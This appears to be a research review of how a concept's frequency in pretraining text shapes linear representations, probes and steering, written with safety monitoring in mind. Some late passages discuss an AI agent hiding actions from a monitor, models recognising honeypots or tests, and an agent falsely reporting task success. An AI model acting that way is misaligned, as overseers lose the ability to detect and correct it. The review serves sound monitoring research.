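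*Convergent Evolution* (2026) goes beyond correlation by training models on text with altered numbers. In one version, the researchers replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how often each occurs, which removed any connection between a number and its surroundings. The models still developed the usual periodic pattern in their number representations. But this pattern did not guarantee that a probe could sort numbers by their remainder after division. The surrounding text and other numbers also help with that task. This fits the finding that a country and its capital need to appear together, and that how often each appears alone is a poorer guide to whether the fact is represented linearly.

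### From facts to yes-or-no properties

Except for this last experiment, none of these studies changed the training text, so something correlated with frequency could be the real cause. For example, terms that often appear together tend to name famous things, which tend to have unambiguous names. There are theoretical reasons to expect frequency itself to matter, and researchers have tested the idea by varying the amount of toxic text in pretraining, but Merullo and colleagues' thresholds are based only on correlation. They also come from models of one to seven billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

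A linear relational embedding must pick one token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands using a map estimated from eight examples, whereas a deception probe chooses between two answers and can train on many more examples. Broad questions are also easier than specific ones about the same kind of subject. In OLMo-3-7B, the map from a landmark to its continent was 92% faithful, compared with 80% for the map to its country. A monitor that only has to recognise that a conversation concerns weapons biology might therefore work at frequencies well below the threshold for individual facts about it.

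The expansion method also missed linear structure that linear probes found in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, trained these probes to reproduce a model's own answers to questions about a sentence, such as its tense or whether it is true. A low causality score may therefore reflect a poor approximation rather than a nonlinear concept, which would weaken the constellation result further.

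The answers about tense and truthfulness were largely linear, while the results for a sentence's language and subjectivity were weaker or depended on the model. A model's answers could be linear even when they were wrong. Llama-3.1-8B struggled to recognise subjective statements, but a probe on its middle layers could approximately reproduce its wrong answers. Truthfulness is much closer to what a deception monitor looks for than a country's capital is, but it is also a very common subject in text. A probe's success on it is therefore weak evidence of how well a probe would work on a yes-or-no property that the model has rarely read about.

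## Why frequency could shape a representation

A model has limited capacity, so training may favor common concepts over rare ones. Training may also end before the model has had enough updates on a rare concept, or the text may use the concept in too few contexts for the model to learn a single direction for it. Researchers have studied these mechanisms mostly in toy models, which are small networks trained on artificial data whose features are known exactly.

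### The cost of dropping a rare feature

A feature is any property of the input that a network might represent, such as "this text is about astronomy". A space of M dimensions has only M directions at right angles to one another, but it has far more that are nearly at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks use these extra directions to store more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it appears slightly active too.

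Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, writes their toy model as

h = Wx,  x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where x lists how strongly each feature is active, and column i of W is the direction for feature i. The network compresses x into the shorter list h and then tries to rebuild it. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a negative b removes small amounts of interference. Training minimises the average of

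L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Suppose the network drops feature i and always outputs zero for it. The error is then xᵢ² when the feature is active and zero when it isn't, so the average loss from dropping it is

Iᵢ · pᵢ · (average of v²)

where pᵢ is how often the feature is active and v is its strength when it is. Other things being equal, dropping a feature that is active once per 100 tokens costs 1,000 times as much as dropping one that is active once per 100,000. In a language model, the counterpart of importance is how much a feature helps to predict the next token, which has little to do with how dangerous it is.

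A network can fit more features into the same number of dimensions when all the features become rarer together. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues' network kept only the two most important when the features were active most of the time. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features that are seldom active together seldom interfere, so overlapping them does little harm. Safety concepts are a different case because they are much rarer than the features they compete with.

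Bal observed this kind of competition with 32 features and eight dimensions. All the features were equally frequent, but each was 10% less important than the one before. Training dropped the ten least important features almost completely and represented the other 22 well. The loss from dropping a feature depends on its importance multiplied by its frequency, so unequal frequencies would probably have a similar effect.

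### Dropped or overlapping

A probe may detect a feature that overlaps with others, but it can't detect one that the network has dropped. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, produced both outcomes in a version of the toy model by adjusting weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks a network's weights. Under what they call weak superposition, the network represented only the most frequent features. Under strong superposition, it represented every feature, but the most frequent ones had longer vectors that overlapped little, while rarer ones had shorter vectors that overlapped more.

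Real language models appear to be in strong superposition. Liu and colleagues examined the vectors that models use to score each possible next token, in four model families with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between these vectors was roughly 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. At 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, that means a typical cosine similarity of about 1/64, or 0.016. They estimate that about m²/2 directions can stay this well separated, or 8.4 million at that width. This is only indirect evidence about rare concepts, because every token has its own vector by design, whereas a deception strategy gets a direction only if training creates one.

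Width also determines which outcome occurs, according to Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*. They trained toy models on 10,000 equally frequent features, of which about 50 were active at a time. In narrow models, some features had vectors of normal length and the others had vectors of almost zero length. As the models became wider, the second group shrank until every feature had a substantial vector. The width at which this happens grows roughly as

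m* ∼ E · ln(n/E)

where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. The reason is that the cost of dropping features doesn't depend on width, while the interference from keeping them falls as width increases and rises with roughly the square of E. For n = 10,000 and E = 50, the formula gives 265, up to a constant factor. Doubling n raises this by only 13%, so the number of features active together matters far more than the total.

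When the features had unequal frequencies, the models had to be wider to represent them all, and the rarest features were the last to gain vectors. More frequent features took up more of the space and had less interference. But Guo and colleagues studied only moderate inequality. In one test, the most common feature was about six times as frequent as the rarest, while the token frequencies that Liu and colleagues measured would imply a ratio of roughly 10,000 across the same number of features.

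### Twelve features in four dimensions

The most direct toy test of whether rarity causes overlap comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, who later tried the same idea on toxic text in a language model. They define a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

where each v is a direction of length 1. They take the absolute value because two opposite directions interfere as much as two identical ones. Since every v has the same length, this measures only overlap. A feature could have low entanglement and still be represented too weakly to detect.

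The researchers generated their data from three Markov chains, random processes that step from one symbol to the next. The chains cycled through the same four symbols under different rules, and each chain produced four distinct sequences, for a total of 12 features. The network was a four-layer transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and its activations had only four entries. The researchers reduced the amount of data from one chain, trained the network ten times on each mixture, and used probes to find the feature directions.

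Some overlap is unavoidable when 12 directions share four dimensions, and the Welch bound gives the minimum. Take N directions of length 1 in M dimensions and put all their dot products into an N × N table. The entries on the diagonal are 1, so they add up to N. The table has at most M nonzero eigenvalues, none of them negative, and these also add up to N. The sum of their squares is smallest when all M are equal to N/M, so it is at least N²/M. That sum equals the sum of all the squared entries in the table. Subtracting the diagonal leaves at least N²/M − N for the other N(N − 1) entries, whose average square is therefore at least

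(N²/M − N) / (N(N − 1)) = (N − M) / (M(N − 1))

The largest overlap can't be smaller than this average, so

largest overlap ≥ √((N − M) / (M(N − 1)))

With N = 12 and M = 4, the right-hand side is √(8/44) = 0.43. The true minimum is somewhat higher, because reaching the bound requires every pair to overlap equally, and at most M(M + 1)/2 = 10 directions can overlap equally in four dimensions. If one feature had a dimension to itself, its entanglement would be zero, but the other 11 would have to share three dimensions, which would raise their bound to 0.52.

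In the trained networks, the average entanglement of the well-represented features was about 0.8, almost twice the bound. Features from the under-represented chain were more entangled, and their entanglement dropped sharply toward 0.8 as their data increased. This fits the worry about rare concepts. However, training left the directions far more bunched than four dimensions require, so a lack of dimensions can't fully explain the entanglement.

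### A probe that fires on the wrong feature

Suppose a rare feature is active once per 100,000 tokens and a common feature once per 100 tokens, independently of each other. Each has a strength of 1 whenever it is active, and the rare feature's direction r has a cosine of 0.5 with the common feature's direction c. A probe that takes the dot product of the activation with r gives 1 when only the rare feature is active and 0.5 when only the common one is.

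In 10 million tokens, the rare feature is active about 100 times and the common one about 100,000 times. A threshold of 0.4 catches all 100 rare cases but also flags nearly 100,000 tokens that contain only the common feature, so about 999 of every 1,000 alarms are false. A threshold of 0.8 removes every false alarm and still catches all the rare cases.

A higher threshold works less well when the features vary in strength. If each strength is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, a strong common feature can look like a weak rare one:

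| Threshold | Rare cases caught, of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 80 | 60,000 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 |

A better remedy is to change the probe's direction. The weights w = r − 0.5c give 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the common feature and 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for the rare one, so the common feature no longer triggers the probe at any strength. Training can find such weights if the harmless examples include the common feature. The rare feature's signal, divided by the length of w, falls from 1 to 0.87, which matters if the activations are noisy. In a model with more features than dimensions, there is usually no direction at right angles to every other feature, so a probe can avoid only the overlaps that cause the most false alarms.

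### Too few updates

A rare feature appears in few training batches, so it may be poorly represented because the network hasn't finished learning it. Bal, an independent researcher, found this while reproducing Elhage and colleagues' results. In one test, the network had 20 features and 20 dimensions, so each feature could have its own dimension. Yet after 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features appeared to share dimensions when each was absent 95% of the time, and about 82% when each was absent 99% of the time. After 8,000 steps, none did, so the apparent superposition was due to under-training.

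Under-training could also have occurred in Li and colleagues' experiment, because reducing a chain's data also reduces how often training updates its features. An experiment that varies only the amount of data can't distinguish under-training from crowding. A wider network would relieve crowding, while longer training on the same mixture would relieve under-training.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, worked out how quickly a simple network without superposition learns each feature. After training time t, the learned share of feature i is

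1 − e^(−ηλᵢt)

where η is the learning rate and λᵢ is proportional to the feature's frequency. By the time the network has learned 99% of one feature, it has learned only about 0.5% of a feature that is 1,000 times rarer.

This ordering disappeared under superposition. When Chen and colleagues forced 1,024 features into fewer dimensions, the network learned common and rare features at similar rates. If this carried over to language models, slow learning would be a less plausible explanation. But they gave every feature a fixed random direction of equal length before training. A language model has to learn these directions, and rarity might slow that learning.

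Merullo and colleagues' thresholds offer some evidence from real models. A concept's share of the text should matter if the main problem is lack of room, because the cost of dropping a feature depends on how often it occurs relative to others, while the number of examples should matter if the main problem is too few updates. The thresholds seemed to depend on the number of examples, which fits under-training better. But the larger OLMo model needed fewer co-occurrences, which fits the lack-of-room explanation, although it may also have learned more from each example.

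### How text could give a concept one direction

Elhage and colleagues suggest that networks represent concepts linearly, as directions, because this suits the way they compute. Each layer mostly multiplies and adds, so it can read a feature in one step if the feature is a direction, while a nonlinear feature would take several layers to decode.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, derive linearity from next-token prediction. A model gives a word y after a context x a probability proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) is the final activation and g(y) is the word's output vector. It follows that

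ln [P(king | x) / P(queen | x)] = f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen))

Suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, the odds of "king" against "queen" are the same as the odds of "man" against "woman". Then g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) have the same dot product with f(x) for every such context x. The two differences must therefore be identical, apart from any component orthogonal to all of these f(x), so gender has a single direction. This condition holds for concepts that are statistically independent of all others. A niche technique or an unusual deception strategy is unlikely to meet it, because such things appear in text mainly alongside a few other topics.

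The researchers consider the condition too strict for real language, so they also studied gradient descent, the standard training method, without it. When the context makes the gender clear, the probability of the wrong word should be close to zero, which requires a very large difference between the two dot products. In a simplified version of this task, they prove that with continued training the differences for all word pairs converge to the same direction. The result holds in the limit of endless training, and a rare concept would presumably still be far from that limit when training stops.

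Narrow coverage could also give a concept different directions in different contexts. In an example with three yes-or-no concepts, the model trains only on contexts that specify the first concept or the first two. The second concept then has one direction when the first is present and another when it is absent. If a strategy appeared only in spy novels, a probe built from those novels might not work on an AI agent's logs.

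The simulations were more reassuring. With three to seven concepts, the directions for the same concept in different combinations had average cosines above 0.97, and the representations remained largely linear when the researchers left out some contexts. But the probability of each concept, given those it depended on, was always between 0.3 and 0.7, so Jiang and colleagues' results don't show what happens to rare concepts.

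### Truth becomes linear after the facts

Rarity can also delay a linear representation without preventing it. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on pairs of statements, each linking a subject to an attribute, such as France to Paris. In 99% of the pairs both statements were true, and in the rest both attributes were random. Recognising that the first statement was false therefore helped to predict the second. They found a weaker version of this pattern in news articles, where two events in the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance.

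The network memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, but a linear probe could distinguish true pairs from false ones only after about 7,500. Until then, the network had the ability without the linear representation. By the time the probe worked, the network had seen roughly a million pairs, 10,000 of them false. Small transformers trained on English sentences also memorised the facts before the linear representation formed. In OLMo-7B, the linear representation had come first for foods and their countries of origin.

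The delay was longer when falsehoods were rarer, probably because recognising them then helped less. If the model knows all the facts and there are many possible attributes, the average gain is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per pair, where ρ is the share of true pairs. This is 1 bit when half the pairs are false, 0.08 when 1% are, and 0.011 when 0.1% are. The linear encoding still emerged at 0.1%, but never when all the pairs were true.

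A linear probe's accuracy also depends on where in the network it is applied. The network included a normalisation step that rescales every activation to a standard length. Before this step, a linear probe did no better than always guessing the more common class. According to Ravfogel and colleagues, a true statement cancels part of the network's own prediction and leaves a shorter vector. A linear probe can't separate short vectors from long ones that point in many directions, but rescaling turns the difference in length into a difference in direction. A nonlinear representation at one point in a network can therefore become linear at the next. This network learned only one relation, with falsehoods chosen at random, and the researchers don't claim that large models encode truth in the same way.

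### What each mechanism predicts

| Mechanism | Predicted representation of a rare concept | What should improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few dimensions, so training drops the feature | Very weak or absent | A wider model, or a larger share of the text |
| Enough dimensions to keep every feature, but with overlap | Entangled and somewhat weak | A wider model, or a larger share of the text |
| Too few updates | Weak, and possibly entangled | Longer training on the same mixture |
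| Too few kinds of context | A different direction in each context, so nonlinear overall | More varied text |
| Little gain from tracking the concept | Nonlinear or absent until late in training | More examples, or text in which the concept helps prediction more |

The theory predicts weak and entangled representations more clearly than nonlinear ones. Models of superposition can't predict nonlinearity, because every feature they store has a direction by assumption. The prediction of nonlinearity rests instead on narrow coverage and late learning. The support for narrow coverage is a three-concept example that did not hold in the simulations. With late learning, the linear encoding still appeared eventually, even when only one pair in a thousand was false.

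## Experiments that change how much a model reads about a concept

To test whether more training text about a concept changes how a model represents it, researchers can change the text and retrain the model from scratch. Every comparison needs its own pretraining run, so researchers use small models and subjects they can add or remove in bulk, such as toxic language, invented biographies and medicine.

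### Adding toxic text to OLMo-1B

After their toy experiment, Li and colleagues trained OLMo-1B models on mixtures of C4, a web corpus filtered to remove toxic and low-quality pages, and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

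The researchers tested how well the models represented toxicity by training a linear probe on each of OLMo-1B's 384 attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. The probes used 8,960 texts from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups that people have rated for toxicity. The researchers compared only the two extremes, no 4chan and 25% 4chan. Average accuracy was higher with 4chan, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18 for the difference, which must be in percentage points because accuracies written as fractions can't differ by more than 1. That is about 17 more correct answers per head on the 1,792 texts set aside for testing. The number of very accurate heads also grew, which matters because steering works best on the heads that represent the concept most clearly.

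The difference was much larger with steering. The researchers shifted the outputs of 30 heads away from toxicity while the models completed 3,000 prompts from each of two datasets, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts. An automated rater scored the completions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more toxic text.

| 4chan share | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
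| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, but it was less toxic at every steering strength. However, the 4chan model with medium steering did slightly worse on Real Toxicity Prompts than the clean model with strong steering. This comparison matters because the same steering strength did more damage to the 4chan model. Strong steering raised loss on ordinary web text (the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token) by 0.28 in the clean model and 0.61 in the 4chan model, so the typical probability of the correct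 token fell by about 24% and 46%, respectively.

Comparing the models at a similar loss is fairer. At a loss of about 2.85, the 4chan model was less than half as toxic as the clean one on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but no better on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3). With weak steering, which hardly raised either model's loss, the 4chan model was less toxic on both datasets.

When toxic text made up more than 10% of the pretraining data, the steered models became more toxic again, though they remained less toxic than the steered model trained only on clean text. One possible reason is that the models' tendency to write toxic text grew faster than the direction for toxicity improved.

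### A common concept made more common

The steering result supports the worry that models are harder to steer on concepts they have read little about. The probe result supports it much less, since a toxicity monitor would lose only about one percentage point of accuracy if the developer left 4chan out. Even that difference is uncertain, because two training runs per mixture are too few to show how much the average varies by chance, and the heads of one model all come from the same run, so they are not independent repetitions. The models with more 4chan also trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion.

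Li and colleagues conclude that toxicity becomes less entangled with other concepts as the amount of toxic training text increases, but they measured the overlap between directions only in the toy network. In OLMo-1B, the closest evidence is the 50 vocabulary tokens nearest to the best probe's direction. About six were toxic in the model trained on clean data, and 11 were toxic in the model trained with 25% 4chan data.

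Methods other than steering also worked better on the 4chan model. A written instruction to be respectful reduced its ToxiGen score from 49.5 to 29.1, and the clean model's from 41.4 to 32.1. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers brought the score to 27.5 in the 4chan model and 38.9 in the clean model. The extra 4chan text may have improved something more general than one direction, such as the model's ability to tell toxic text from other text.

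4chan also has its own slang and in-jokes. A model trained on a lot of it may learn a direction for "text from this forum", and steering away from that direction would remove the toxicity along with the slang. The probe result is less open to this objection because ToxiGen's statements do not come from 4chan. Adding polite forum posts to one model's training data and toxic passages in ordinary web prose to another's would help separate style from toxicity.

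Toxicity was also never rare in these experiments. At a 5% share, the training data included about a billion tokens of 4chan. The clean model's unsteered score of 41.4 suggests that it had learned a lot about toxic language from C4 alone. The experiment made a fairly common concept very common, so it is weak evidence about rare concepts, such as a hazardous technique described a few dozen times in the training text.

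### Repeating a fact and rewording it

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, varied how they presented a fixed set of facts. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography with the person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on the biographies until it could complete them almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it with the same questions about the other half.

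| Text about each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five biographies in different words, same sentence order | 41% |
| One biography with its sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

Repetition did not make up for the lack of variety. A larger, 682-million-parameter model was trained on each person's single biography 1,350 times and still failed on people whose questions were not in its training data. The small model got a third of birth dates right, which accounted for most of its 9.7% accuracy. The birth date always came directly after the name in the biographies.

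Allen-Zhu and Li trained a linear classifier on a language model's last layer to predict each of a person's six attributes, such as their employer, at different points in their biography. Training also slightly adjusted the model's input vectors, so they call the probe nearly linear. In a model that had read one biography per person, the probe identified the employer about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. This suggests the model had learned something like "born on this date and studied at this university, therefore works at this company". In a model that had read five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the probe could identify all six attributes near the start, before the text had mentioned any of them.

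A second probe, which saw only the person's name, supported the same conclusion, and its accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on the questions. The model had learned to encode each fact nearly linearly in its representation of the name when it trained on varied text, but not when it trained on repetitions of the same text.

This is the clearest causal evidence that the training text can determine whether a representation is linear, but it points to the variety of that text rather than frequency. In the repeated biographies, a name and an employer appeared together hundreds of times, yet a probe could not recover the employer from the name alone. On the open web, pairs that often appear together usually do so in many different sentences, so variety could explain some of the correlation that Merullo and colleagues found between co-occurrence and linearity. A model probably learns less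 from many copies of one passage than from the same number of different passages.

The model could sometimes answer questions about a person without having seen varied text about them. When the researchers mixed the questions and answers about half of the people into pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. Varied text about other people also helped. The researchers added another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them had not changed. Probing also showed that the original people's attributes had become more directly attached to their names.

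The celebrity result is evidence against the worry. A model might form a usable representation of a rare pathogen because it has read varied descriptions of common ones, and the same might be true of rare and common forms of deception. But text about the common cases seems to help only if it has a similar form. Replacing the celebrity biographies with general text from Wikipedia and books improved the model's English but left it poor at extracting the biographical facts. Filtering could also prevent this benefit if it removes well-covered related topics along with the hazardous one.

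These results all come from small models and invented facts with many possible answers. A yes-or-no property such as deception has no name for a model to attach it to. The researchers also did not test steering.

### Removing a subject

Filtering experiments instead remove a subject that ordinary training text covers. O'Brien and colleagues' main result was that models trained on the filtered text lacked ability in the removed subject, biology relevant to weapons. They measured this ability with a public set of multiple-choice questions. Because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, they also tested the models without showing the options together, by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to the answers. On this test the filtered models did no better than chance, though they kept their general abilities. They also resisted attempts to teach them the subject with up to 300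 million tokens of text about it.

These results are evidence against the premise that a model can still use a rare concept well enough to cause harm, but they don't show what happened to the model's representation of the concept. O'Brien and colleagues left the internal mechanisms of the model's ignorance for future research.

One indirect sign suggests that some representation remains in the filtered models. The researchers applied circuit breaking, a further training step that changes a model's activations on harmful text and preserves them on harmless text. It stopped the filtered models from using hazardous passages supplied in the prompt. To work without also disrupting activations on harmless text, circuit breaking presumably needed a difference between the models' activations on the two kinds of text, which either already existed or was created by the extra training.

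*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* examined the activations directly. Its models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medicine as a substitute for a hazardous subject. A classifier identified the medical tokens in the training text. In one version, the researchers replaced these tokens with a placeholder. In another, the model could read the tokens but was not trained to predict them. A third version, included for comparison, removed whole documents. This discarded a lot of harmless text, since only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

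Hiding tokens was the most effective filtering method. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for whole-document filtering. All the filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

### Recognising a subject without knowing it

A linear probe could still label tokens as medical or non-medical in the same filtered models. It was only slightly less accurate than on unfiltered models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. A developer could therefore remove a subject from the training data and still use a broad monitor to detect conversations about it.

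The researchers suspect that the probe mainly separates tokens the model has trained on from tokens it has not. If so, it responds more to unfamiliar text than to medical content. It might then also react to other text missing from pretraining, such as the name of a recent product, unless the probe's harmless training examples include enough of that text.

A narrower test supports this explanation. The researchers trained probes to distinguish neurology papers from infectious disease papers. Probes on models trained with token filtering did much worse than probes on unfiltered models, although they could still separate each field from non-medical text. Probes on models trained with whole-document filtering did better than those on token-filtered models, perhaps because scattered medical passages remained in the training text.

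This is the most direct evidence for the worry from any filtering experiment. Removing text left the broad category readable but blurred the distinctions within it. A safety monitor often needs such distinctions, for example between a question about growing a dangerous virus and one about vaccinating against it. Both questions would be unfamiliar to a model that had read nothing about viruses. However, the published comparison used models with only 61 million parameters. The gap in recognising medicine as a whole was widest in small models, so the gap in making distinctions within medicine might also shrink in larger ones.

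A finer property can survive filtering in at least one kind of model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) probed Evo2-7B, a DNA sequence model, for the virulence of different influenza viruses. Although the model's training data had been filtered, a linear probe on its best layer reached a correlation of 0.46 with the true values. That accounts for about a fifth of the variation, which is too little for a dependable monitor but more than would be expected if the model were entirely unfamiliar with these viruses. Genetic sequences follow shared biochemical rules, so a DNA model may infer more about a virus missing from its training data than a language model can about a technique missing from its own.

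The token-filtering paper also includes a small test of adding text. To build a better classifier, its researchers trained one pair of 61-million-parameter models on educational web pages and another pair on a mixture that was half medical research papers. They then trained linear probes to find medical tokens and scored them with F1, which rises as a probe catches more medical tokens and falls as it raises more false alarms. With the medical papers added, F1 rose from 0.830 to 0.834 on one test set and fell from 0.880 to 0.877 on another. The change is practically zero, though the researchers count it as a slight improvement. Together with the one-point difference for toxicity, this suggests that a probe for a broad, familiar category gains little from more pretraining text.

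The researchers also fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model trained with hidden tokens refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with whole-document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, though it did better when the refusal was a single special token instead of a sentence. Refusing all health questions requires only a broad distinction between health and other subjects, but answering questions about headaches while refusing questions about toxins would require the finer distinctions that token filtering had weakened.

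### Precise knowledge and general propensities

Removing toxic text made models harder to steer away from toxicity, while removing medical tokens made models easier to train to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the results differ because of what each filter targets. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training text, so removing that part can remove the ability. A propensity, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests, requires no precise knowledge, and a model can develop it from text that no filter would catch. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on text filtered for harmful content in general, and these did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

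*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* explains the difference by what detection requires. A model that has never trained on medical words can recognise them by their unfamiliarity. Toxic statements mostly consist of words the model knows well from harmless contexts, so it can detect them only if it has learned what makes a combination of familiar words toxic. This explanation fits the speculation about knowledge and propensities, but neither study varied the type of target within one experiment. The toxicity and medicine studies also used different corpora and models, and changed the text in different ways.

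Both accounts support filtering for a niche hazard such as a weapons technique. The filtered model lacks the technique, and a broad probe can still detect when a conversation turns to the subject. Filtering also weakens the model's distinctions, which becomes a problem if the model regains the ability without them. The token-filtering researchers suggest that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through a filter. Nobody knows whether such a model would also recover a clear direction for the skill.

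Filtering pretraining text to remove a propensity could be worse than doing nothing, because the model might keep the behaviour but represent it less well. That would weaken the tools developers use to suppress it. The toxicity experiment supports this for steering, but the loss for probes was too small to matter much.

Unusual forms of deception require both a propensity and knowledge. For example, an AI agent that hides its actions from a monitor needs a willingness to deceive and some precise knowledge of how monitors work. The token-filtering paper mentions proposals to remove text from training data if it discusses the monitoring of models' reasoning or honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, and its researchers expect their results to extend to such text. A model trained without this text might be worse at evading tests. It might also represent being tested less distinctly,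 which would make that representation harder to suppress during an audit, a technique Anthropic used with Claude Opus 4.6.

Researchers could test part of this without training new language models. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models, which have the same architecture and matched amounts of training. Comparing probes for specific biological hazards, trained on the same labelled examples in each model, would show how much fine detail a model still represents when a hazardous subject is rare in its training text.

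## Weak, nonlinear or absent: telling the cases apart

When a probe fails on a rare concept, the remedy depends on whether the representation is weak, nonlinear or missing. Steering vectors complicate this, because they can fail on a concept that a linear probe detects perfectly.

### Four states

A concept can be in one of four states at a given layer of a model. It is absent if no function of the activation predicts it better than chance. It is faint or entangled if the best linear probe beats chance but makes many errors, and a nonlinear probe does little better. It is readable only nonlinearly if every linear probe stays near chance but some nonlinear probe is accurate. It is linear but not aligned with the output if a linear probe is accurate, but pushing the activation along the concept's direction doesn't make the model more likely to express the concept.

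| State | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Chance | Chance | No effect on the concept |
| Faint or entangled | Above chance, with many errors | About the same | Weak effect, or side effects on other concepts |
| Readable only nonlinearly | Near chance | Accurate | Little or no effect |
| Linear but not aligned with the output | Accurate | Accurate | Little or no effect at that layer |

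Suppose that a faint concept shifts the activation along one direction by d standard deviations, and that the activations otherwise follow the same normal distribution with or without it. The best possible AUROC is then

Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.98 for d = 3 and 0.64 for d = 0.5. The best probe in this case is linear, so a larger probe can't help, and more labelled examples only bring the probe closer to 0.64. Averaging over 36 tokens would raise d from 0.5 to 3, but only if the noise were independent from one token to the next, which is optimistic.

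In the nonlinear case, suppose the first entry of an activation, h₁, is 1 if an AI agent reports that it succeeded at a task and 0 if it reports failure. The second entry, h₂, is 1 if it really succeeded and 0 if it didn't. The report is false at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and true at (0, 0) and (1, 1). No straight line separates the false pair from the true pair, so a linear probe classifies at most three of the four points correctly. Both pairs have the same mean, (0.5, 0.5), so the usual steering vector, the difference between the means, is zero. But the nonlinear function h₁ + h₂ − 2h₁h₂ equals 1 for every false report and 0 for every true one. A monitor could also read each entry with its own linear probe and compare the two results.

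### The Linear Accessibility Profile

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposed a set of measurements called the Linear Accessibility Profile, which builds on the logit lens. A model normally makes its prediction by rescaling the activation at its last layer and multiplying it by an output matrix. The logit lens does the same with the activation at an earlier layer. The main measure, A_lin, is the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct answer first. Computing it requires no training.

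The second measure, A_mlp, first passes the activation through a small trained network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which adds a nonlinear correction. The probe gap is the difference between the two:

Δ = A_mlp − A_lin

The third measure is how much a small random change to the layer's activations affects the output. Steering tends to fail at layers where this effect is large.

Billa distinguishes three regimes. If A_mlp is low, the model doesn't yet represent the concept at that layer, and no steering method can work. If A_mlp is high but A_lin is low, the concept is present but a difference-of-means vector fails. SAE features might work there, though the paper doesn't test this. If A_lin is high, a difference-of-means vector works.

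The reason is that the output step, C, is roughly linear:

C(h + v) ≈ C(h) + C(v)

A steering vector v therefore makes a word more likely only if C(v) gives that word a high score. In Gemma-2-2B, the vector contrasting one continent with another ranked the intended word third in the vocabulary, and steering raised the word's probability by about 20 percentage points. The vector contrasting odd with even numbers ranked the intended word 15,198th out of about 256,000, and steering raised its probability by less than one percentage point.

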